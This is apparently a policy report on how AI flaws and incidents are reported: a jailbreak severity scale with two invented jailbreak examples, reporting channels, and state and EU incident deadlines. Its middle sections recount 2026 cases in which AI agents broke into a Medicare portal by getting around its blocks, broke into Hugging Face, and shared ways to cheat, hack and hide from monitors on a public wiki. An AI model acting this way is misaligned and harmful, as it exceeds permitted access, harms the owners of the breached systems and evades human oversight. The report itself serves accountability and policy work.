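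The group built FLARE-AI, a website that puts much of the 2025 proposal into practice. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess as evidence. The site directs people with such material to the proper authorities. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, which the reporter can keep or send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

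One recipient, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has long done this work for ordinary software. Its staff review the report and, if it merits action, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This comes close to the coordination centre that Longpre's group wanted, but it lacks the promised public record of every developer's response. The website is still a demonstration (MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*), and nobody has measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

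There has been less progress on legal protection for researchers. Bommasani and colleagues supported it in their report for California. CISA's guide offers sample wording for companies to promise that they will treat good-faith research as authorised and not sue over it. Companies can ignore this advice, and those that adopt the wording must still decide whether jailbreaking a model counts as security research. Google, for example, accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its vulnerability programme and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

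None of this requires a developer to answer a report by a particular date. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) recommends that developers name the team responsible for responding and publish time limits for its decisions.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic proposed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in June 2026 has four criteria. In a later draft, Anthropic turned them into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a jailbreak that unlocked advice on biological weapons.

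- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other public AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. A score of 0 ends the process, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
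- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Scorers can raise it, for example if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another flaw, but they cannot lower it.

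Two invented jailbreaks, one narrow and one universal, illustrate this. In the narrow one, a tester gets a model to write an attack by describing it as homework. The attack exploits one old, well-known flaw in a home router. The jailbreak works about once in ten tries, and the tester has posted it online. The universal one is a paragraph of text that gets expert help on the first try when pasted before almost any hacking request. Its tester found it in an afternoon and told only the developer.

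For simplicity, the table scores every criterion from 0 to 4. Two honest scorers, Ana and Ben, assess both jailbreaks.

| Criterion | Narrow, Ana | Narrow, Ben | Universal, Ana | Universal, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Result | CJS-0 | 6 points | 12 points | 16 points |

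Ana gives the narrow jailbreak 0 for capability because free hacking tools already include an attack on this router. Ben thinks those tools take time to set up, and that the model would save even a professional about an hour. Both views are reasonable, but scoring ends with Ana's 0, whereas under Ben's view the public posting adds four points.

They disagree about the universal jailbreak because of the draft's wording. The draft gives a discoverability score of 0 if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential, and the full score if the technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public. This jailbreak fits both descriptions. Ben's answer seems safer, since other people could still do the same afternoon-long search even if the tester tells no one.

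Ana and Ben would still agree that the universal jailbreak is far worse, so even a rough scale could help officials decide which reports need an answer that day. Disagreements are more likely about jailbreaks of moderate severity, especially about which existing tools to compare them with.

That comparison also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner detects it. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer considered.

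If several developers' models are equally powerful and equally easy to jailbreak, each new jailbreak scores low on this scale for capability gain because attackers can already get plenty of help from the other models. A low score can show that the jailbreak is no reason to single out one company, but not that the whole group of models is safe to have on sale.

### Where a report can go

Developers receive many reports through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme in the summer of 2026 for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd for security flaws and a separate form for harmful content.

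Anthropic also promised to have a team watch its most important reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it will start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Constant monitoring should ensure that a report sent on Friday night does not wait until Monday, but it does less to speed up the repair.

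The federal government has its own channel, Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026. It is the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 called for, and participation is voluntary (National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements become cases in CISA's disclosure programme (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

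Removing duplicates is useful when many people search the same software with similar AI models. But at least two industry programmes, Akrites and Athena, already had much the same purpose as Gold Eagle, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The administration did not name the participating companies when it launched Gold Eagle. The programme also relied on a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about security threats, and at the time Congress had extended that law only to the end of September.

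The clearinghouse may not help someone who wants to report a jailbreak, because the order mentions only software vulnerabilities. A browser flaw found by Claude clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak that makes Claude find such flaws for a criminal may not. CISA's disclosure programme does cover AI, and the law behind the programme defines a vulnerability as anything in software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A jailbreak arguably fits that definition, and CISA could settle the question by stating on its website whether jailbreaks count.

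Since 17 November, CISA has accepted reports only through a new platform, VINCE-NT, although the CERT Coordination Center still takes reports through the older one, VINCE (CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*). FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, so its users may have to report a flaw again through VINCE-NT if they want CISA to act.

### More reports than repairs

Better channels bring in more reports, and software companies already have more than they can handle. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The count includes flaws that people found without AI, but AI is thought to be the main cause of the increase. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

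Repairs have not kept pace. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit has more than 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing mandatory deadlines for fixing them. He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination "does not create the engineers" needed to do the work. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects the people who maintain software, many of them volunteers, to "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's new deadlines.

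A shorter deadline cannot solve this alone. If a team receives ten valid reports a week and can repair six, in order of arrival, its backlog grows by four a week. By the seventh week, a new report waits more than 30 days for repair, and by the twentieth week, more than 90. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 makes the team start missing it about three months earlier, unless the change also leads to more engineers being hired or repairs being automated. Anthropic is trying to help by sending a proposed fix with its reports where it can.

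AI developers could face the same problem with jailbreaks. They have more money than volunteer programmers, but they cannot add a filter for every report without blocking more honest users. They need some way to rank the reports, even if the current draft ranking is imperfect.

### When a regulator should hear too

The case for telling a regulator is strongest when the developer has a reason to play down the flaw. A company may call a jailbreak minor because fixing it would annoy customers, or keep quiet about a weakness that its competitors share. A regulator can warn hospitals and banks, have the attack tried on other models, and have the fix checked. If someone finds a universal jailbreak of a model that is very good at hacking, even a few days' delay could be harmful.

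The main argument against it comes from the Fable 5 case. A regulator with the power to withdraw a model may do so before anyone has properly checked the report, and that risk discourages reporting. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely.

A government may want to exploit a reported flaw. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use. CISA exempts reports received through its disclosure programme from this process, but a researcher who calls another agency may not have that protection.

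It would make sense for outsiders to report most flaws to both the developer and a technical coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which cannot take a model off the market. The coordinator could confirm the flaw, try it on other companies' models and, if the result was serious, inform the regulator and attach the developer's reply. It could also inform the regulator if the developer did not reply within 15 days. Anthropic will seek outside help after the same period if a software maintainer does not answer its flaw reports. A universal jailbreak of a dangerous model, or any flaw that attackers are already using, should go to the regulator the same day.

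The coordinator would need staff who understand AI models, and enough access to the models to test them quickly. Without these, reports would wait in another queue, and people with urgent findings would go back to calling whichever official they knew.

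## How fast incidents must be reported

Flaw reports are mostly voluntary, but the law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, in which something has already gone wrong.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) separates safety and rights incidents, which a model causes, from security incidents, in which an outsider compromises the model. The laws on the largest models cover some incidents of both kinds. The Future Society (2026), summarising an international discussion in Athens, argued that records of past incidents provide the evidence needed to refine and enforce "red lines" (prohibitions) for AI.

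An incident-reporting rule specifies what counts as an incident, what starts the reporting period (the trigger), how long the developer has to report, and who receives the report. The trigger can matter more than the length of the period, although the length gets the most attention. A developer that has 15 days from when it first suspects an incident may have to report sooner than one that has 72 hours from the end of a long investigation.

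### The rules in California, New York and the EU

| Rule | What counts | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Critical safety incident" | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | "Critical safety incident" | Developer determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
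| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
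| EU code | Death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain breaches of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days | Same |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines critical safety incidents narrowly, with three of the four kinds requiring harm that has already occurred. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and the second is death or injury after the developer loses control of the model. The third is a catastrophe, meaning a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

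The fourth kind of incident does not require anyone to be hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The law therefore usually does not cover a model that breaks into someone's computers without hurting anyone, unless the model also deceives its developer in this way.

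New York uses nearly the same definition, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it is stricter about when the reporting period starts. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open. California's law doesn't specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it first suspects one or when it has confirmed the facts.

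The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the law firm Willkie (2025), also covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final law defines incidents more narrowly and caps fines at $3 million. It covers about the same small set of events as California's law but sets a much shorter deadline.

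The EU code sets different reporting periods for different harms. A developer has two days to report a disrupted power grid but ten to report a death. The shorter period may be meant to warn other grid operators while they can still protect themselves against a continuing attack. It may also take days to connect a death to a model at all.

The European rules also require a developer to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The root cause analysis can come later. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents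 involving general-purpose AI models*.

A separate reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers only that duty. A company may therefore have to file two reports if a general-purpose model causes harm inside a high-risk product.

### What recipients do with the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not require the office to reply to the developer or warn anyone in danger. New York's office has similar duties and must also consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. The EU code binds the developers that signed it and sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond.

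California, New York and the European Commission have not published incident counts. California's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents, but not how many. California's reporting deadline has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has reported an incident under it.

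California's first total of reported incidents may be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report. The state can fine large developers for not reporting. Smaller companies that train very large models must also report, but the law provides no fine if they don't.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

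In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show how news of the breach was passed on. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets them out chronologically, in Australian time.

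The breach happened early on 19 June, still 18 June in the United States. As part of a test, OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then tried the Medicare statistics portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the impact relatively minor.

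OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at first. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, a difference that time zones may explain.

In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known about it, although others at the company had, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. If so, Altman still did not know about the breach about three weeks after OpenAI's security team recorded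 it.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, using the agency's public address for reporting security weaknesses. The message described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They spent the following days confirming that the weakness was real, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, on 15 September.

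The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

The breach therefore went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Press reports often give a total of 84 days instead of 83 because they count from the American date. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

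OpenAI attributed the 29 days it took to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, and was still working out what standard to apply. He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

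Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm to a foreign government would also have caused trouble. But Services Australia could have started examining its own server before the investigation was finished. A short message on 12 August would have let it close the security hole about four weeks earlier.

OpenAI also reported the incident through a channel meant for reporting flaws. The staff who check such an inbox first ask whether a weakness exists, which is sensible for tip-offs from strangers. This report was more urgent because someone had already been inside the server, and OpenAI could have phoned Australia's cybersecurity officials. Australia's systems had failed too. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

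### The Medicare dates under each deadline

Every deadline in the table runs from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the breach. OpenAI told Services Australia about it on 10 September.

| Rule | Report due by | Would it have applied? | Would OpenAI have had to tell Services Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, California and New York | 13 August | No. Nobody's life was in danger | No |
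| 2 days, EU code | 14 August | No. The breach did not disrupt critical infrastructure | No |
| 72 hours, New York | 15 August | No. The law was not in force, and the harm was too small | No |
| 5 days, EU code | 17 August | Doubtful. The code covers cyberattacks, but the victim was outside the EU and the model was internal | No |
| 15 days, California | 27 August | Very probably not. Nobody died or was injured | No |

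OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines, even the longest by two weeks. Yet it probably broke none of the rules, because the breach fell outside their definitions or the law was not yet in force. The European rule comes closest to applying. The Commission could already enforce the AI Act by then, and it has since questioned OpenAI about agents that escaped from tests. The Commission could argue that a successful attack on a government server is a serious breach wherever the server is located.

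Even if one of these rules had applied, OpenAI would have reported to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and none of the rules requires a developer to tell the victim. A victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't repair the weakness or check what else the intruder touched. The Californian and New York offices are allowed but not required to pass a report to other government bodies, and neither law mentions foreign governments.

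The existing Australian rules did not help either. Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations* (2025) describes a duty to report ransomware payments within 72 hours, but it did not apply because nobody had demanded a ransom. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities.

If the deadline had run from the breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 June under a 72-hour limit, or by 4 July under a 15-day one. It could not have met either deadline, because it did not yet know about the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten the 54 days before discovery, which were almost two-thirds of the delay.

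### What Australia proposed

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. It plans to set up an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government of cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government also agreed to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model if it did not take reasonable steps to do so.

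Albanese said companies would have to report both "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This covers much more than California's definition, and the Medicare breach would presumably count as both.

The Australian government has not said how long companies would have to report an incident. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggested that the duty might copy recent Australian laws that give firms 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would be useful because a company that expects to be prosecuted has a strong reason to tell no one until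 its lawyers have finished their work. Ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027.

The Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police told parliament it had not opened an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime, although the prime minister had described the break-in on television.

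### Other escapes that became public late

The Medicare breach was one of several cases in 2026 in which models left their test environments or used the internet in ways their developers had not intended. The table compares the dates of OpenAI's best-documented cases.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploads a file to the internet so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
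| Agents put files online to share them with each other | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Agents write to one another on a public German wiki | By June 2026 | Early September 2026 | More than 2 months |
| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 97 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Less than a month |

In the wiki case, outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which used the pages to share ways of cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors (Fortune, 2026). About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company looked at the site, which suggests that someone at OpenAI knew about it before the public did. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI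 acknowledged the incident only after Reuters reported it, and said the industry had no clear standard for such disclosures.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had been running a "lengthy, deep investigation" since the Hugging Face break-in and had found no breaches of Australian government systems.

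Hugging Face is the exception in the table, probably because the victim was a technology company that could investigate for itself. US state attorneys general relied on facts already in the public record when they wrote to OpenAI on 4 August. They asked the company to preserve its documents about the intrusion and warned that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026).

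Some escapes began in tests run by an evaluator. On 29 July the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI about hacking tests in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, and the invented name of one practice target happened to match a real website. In such cases the evaluator may know before the developer does. The state laws require only developers to report, so the public depends on the evaluator to tell its client promptly.

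On 16 September, OpenAI published a procedure for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can flag an incident, and safety staff then decide whether the company should disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Counted from 12 August, those periods would have ended on 20 and 28 August.

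Complex cases, including those that involve other organisations, have no time limit. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in would have been one (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). The Medicare breach would almost certainly have been another. The procedure is therefore fastest for incidents that affected nobody outside the company. After the Australian case, Kwon went further and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

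### Short deadlines, long deadlines and reports in stages

A short deadline lets other people protect themselves. It also helps investigators, because evidence of an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. The law firm Freshfields says that under European rules for high-risk systems, a company investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

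The drawback is that a company may know very little after 72 hours. It may send a page of cautious legal language that helps nobody, or report every oddity in case one turns out to matter. The number of reports could also be large. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If each had been a separate serious incident under the EU code and had taken twelve weeks to resolve, OpenAI would have owed a first report, two updates and a final report on each, or about 400 documents. Developers can reduce the number by combining similar incidents, as the code allows, but one company's reports could still keep a small office busy for months.

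A longer deadline gives the developer time to find out what happened and write a report the recipient can use. Fifteen days seems enough for a good account of most incidents, but it is too long if an intruder still has access or if the model is running elsewhere with the same fault.

Staged reporting avoids most of this conflict. The first notice needs only what the recipient must know to act: which system the model reached, when, and whether the incident could still be happening. The developer sends an explanation once it has one. The EU code works roughly this way, and so do the European rules for high-risk systems, which explicitly allow an incomplete first report. California and New York let a developer amend its report but do not require it to, so the developer may never add to a first report that lacks detail.

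It would make sense for the developer to send the first notice to the victim as well as the regulator. The developer knows whose system its model entered, and passing the message through the regulator adds another delay. The main risk is that an early notice will be wrong. The victim would then waste some hours checking a server, which is much less harmful than leaving a weakness open for a month.

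Deadlines also have to be enforced. Services Australia, the agency that waited 29 days for OpenAI's email, sent 165 data breach notices to the privacy regulator over seven years, and an audit found that 117 of them came at least 50 days after it knew of the breach (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). An earlier internal audit had found that the agency was not completing its assessments within the 30 days the law allows.

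A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. In the week before Kwon appeared at the inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review of past runs, which covers about 50 petabytes of data. A competitor that skipped such a review would save the money and have nothing to report. The EU code partly deals with this by requiring developers to monitor their models, check outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and make it easy for users to report incidents. California's law requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents but does not set a minimum effort for finding them.

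### Warnings between governments

The Medicare breach crossed a border, and the first official notice of it went to a public inbox. Governments have begun to set up more direct channels. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The case for such a channel is strong, because a government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its computers may take it for a deliberate attack. A quick message that a test has gone wrong could prevent retaliation if that government believes it.

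However, governments can only pass on what they know, and no general rule in the United States requires companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models when they discover it. If OpenAI had handled a breach in Beijing as it handled the one in Canberra, American officials might have had nothing to pass on for weeks, and the Chinese government might have found the intruder first.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The Call sets no deadlines, so a company could take 29 days to send an alert and still claim to have kept its promise.

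## What drug and aircraft approval show about deadlines and withheld findings

Too few AI release decisions are public to measure how a deadline affects a review, or how much the public misses when a company withholds a regulator's objections. Researchers have studied both questions in drug approval, where there are many more decisions to compare. The evidence from aircraft approval is a single case, the Boeing 737 MAX, in which official inquiries traced how parts of a regulator missed a software change.

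### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale. A 1992 law introduced company fees to help fund its reviews, and the agency has since aimed to finish reviews by set dates. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, and a company does not win approval automatically if the agency misses one.

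In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined how the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. If the deadlines did not affect review quality, and the two groups of drugs were otherwise alike, later safety problems should have been about equally common in both.

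| Later problem | Odds ratio, drugs approved near the deadline against others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is large. If companies had to withdraw 2% of the other drugs, they would have had to withdraw about 10% of those approved near the deadline. But the confidence interval is wide, so that 10% could be as low as 2.6% or as high as 36%. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate depends on a small number of drugs.

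FDA staff wrote to the journal that the study's data contained errors and that the differences in safety were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and maintained that the pattern remained. Moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result, so the original odds ratios are best read as rough estimates.

Later studies make the general finding more credible. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near the deadline had later safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li looked at informal deadlines in several countries. Approvals surged in December, at the ends of months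 and before major holidays, and the drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects afterwards.

None of these studies could assign drugs to deadlines at random. Reviewers probably finish easy cases early and argue about doubtful ones until the last weeks, so drugs approved near a deadline may be riskier however carefully the FDA reviews them. Downing's team also found fewer safety problems among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which is consistent with this. This explanation accounts less well for the December surge, because there is no obvious reason for doubtful drugs to reach the end of their reviews just before Christmas. Deadlines probably do some harm, but less than the 2008 figures suggest.

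The FDA has since introduced vouchers, in 2025, for even quicker reviews of drugs that matched national priorities. By November 2026, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval and the agency had reportedly shelved the scheme, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA replied that work on the scheme was continuing. It is too early to compare the safety of those drugs with that of others.

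For AI, these studies are more useful for understanding the end of a review than for choosing its length. Reviewers who must decide on day 30 may settle their remaining doubts in the developer's favour. A simple model of review length, like the one applied earlier to AI tests, leaves this out because it treats day 29 the same as day 3. The FDA can partly address the problem by extending its target date by three months if a company submits major new evidence late in a review. Reviewers of AI models could have a similar right to extend a review by days or weeks when the developer sends a substantially different version.

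The time limits for drug review would not suit AI. A drug's chemical composition stays the same during a ten-month review, whereas a developer may replace its leading AI model within that time. FDA reviewers also have a standard to apply. A company must provide substantial evidence that its drug works and show that its benefits outweigh its risks. No government has an agreed equivalent for AI. A rushed drug reviewer may apply the standard badly, but without a standard for AI, it would be hard even to show afterwards that a rushed decision had been wrong.

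### What drug companies said about refusals

When the FDA will not approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why and often suggesting what the company could do next. For decades the agency treated most of these letters as confidential, so the public depended on the company's account.

Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues checked those accounts against 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. They divided each letter into separate statements about what was wrong with the application, 687 in all, and looked for each one in the company's press release. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, describes the method and the main results:

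| What the FDA told the company | How much of it the company disclosed |
|---|---|
| All deficiencies | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Deficiencies in effectiveness | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Deficiencies in safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| The company needs a new clinical trial | 19 of 32 letters (59%) |
| More patients died with the drug than without it | 1 of 7 letters |

In 11 of the 61 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release included nothing from the letter, so the public learned none of the FDA's reasons in 39% of cases.

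The figure of 14% makes companies look somewhat worse than they were. The average letter had 11 criticisms, some of them minor, and a press release listing them all would be hard to read. Companies were much better at disclosing that they needed a new trial, which investors most wanted to know. The six companies that did not mention higher death rates are harder to excuse. The researchers also tried to identify which kinds of company disclosed more, but 61 letters were too few to show much, according to Pink Sheet's *Press Releases Are ‘Incomplete Substitutes’ For FDA Letters* (2015).

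Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an inadequate application. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* that companies announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 5% of the reasons. FDA staff carried out both studies, and the agency had an interest in showing that companies misrepresented its decisions. But the staff counted statements in documents, which leaves less room for bias than judging whether a company had been misleading.

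AI developers have similar reasons to be selective. OpenAI, for example, did not describe the changes it made to GPT-5.6 during its talks with the government. Some developers have been franker than the drug companies. Anthropic published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Still, the drug studies suggest that the public should not expect a developer to disclose most of a regulator's objections when the regulator does not publish them itself.

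### How the FDA began to publish its refusals

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010. Drug companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information, and the FDA did not act on the proposal. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, later said it hadn't published them because removing the confidential parts would have taken too many staff.

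The FDA published its first large collection of complete response letters, more than 200 of them, in July 2025. All concerned drugs that it had later approved, and most were already public in the files on those drugs (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The more important change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them.

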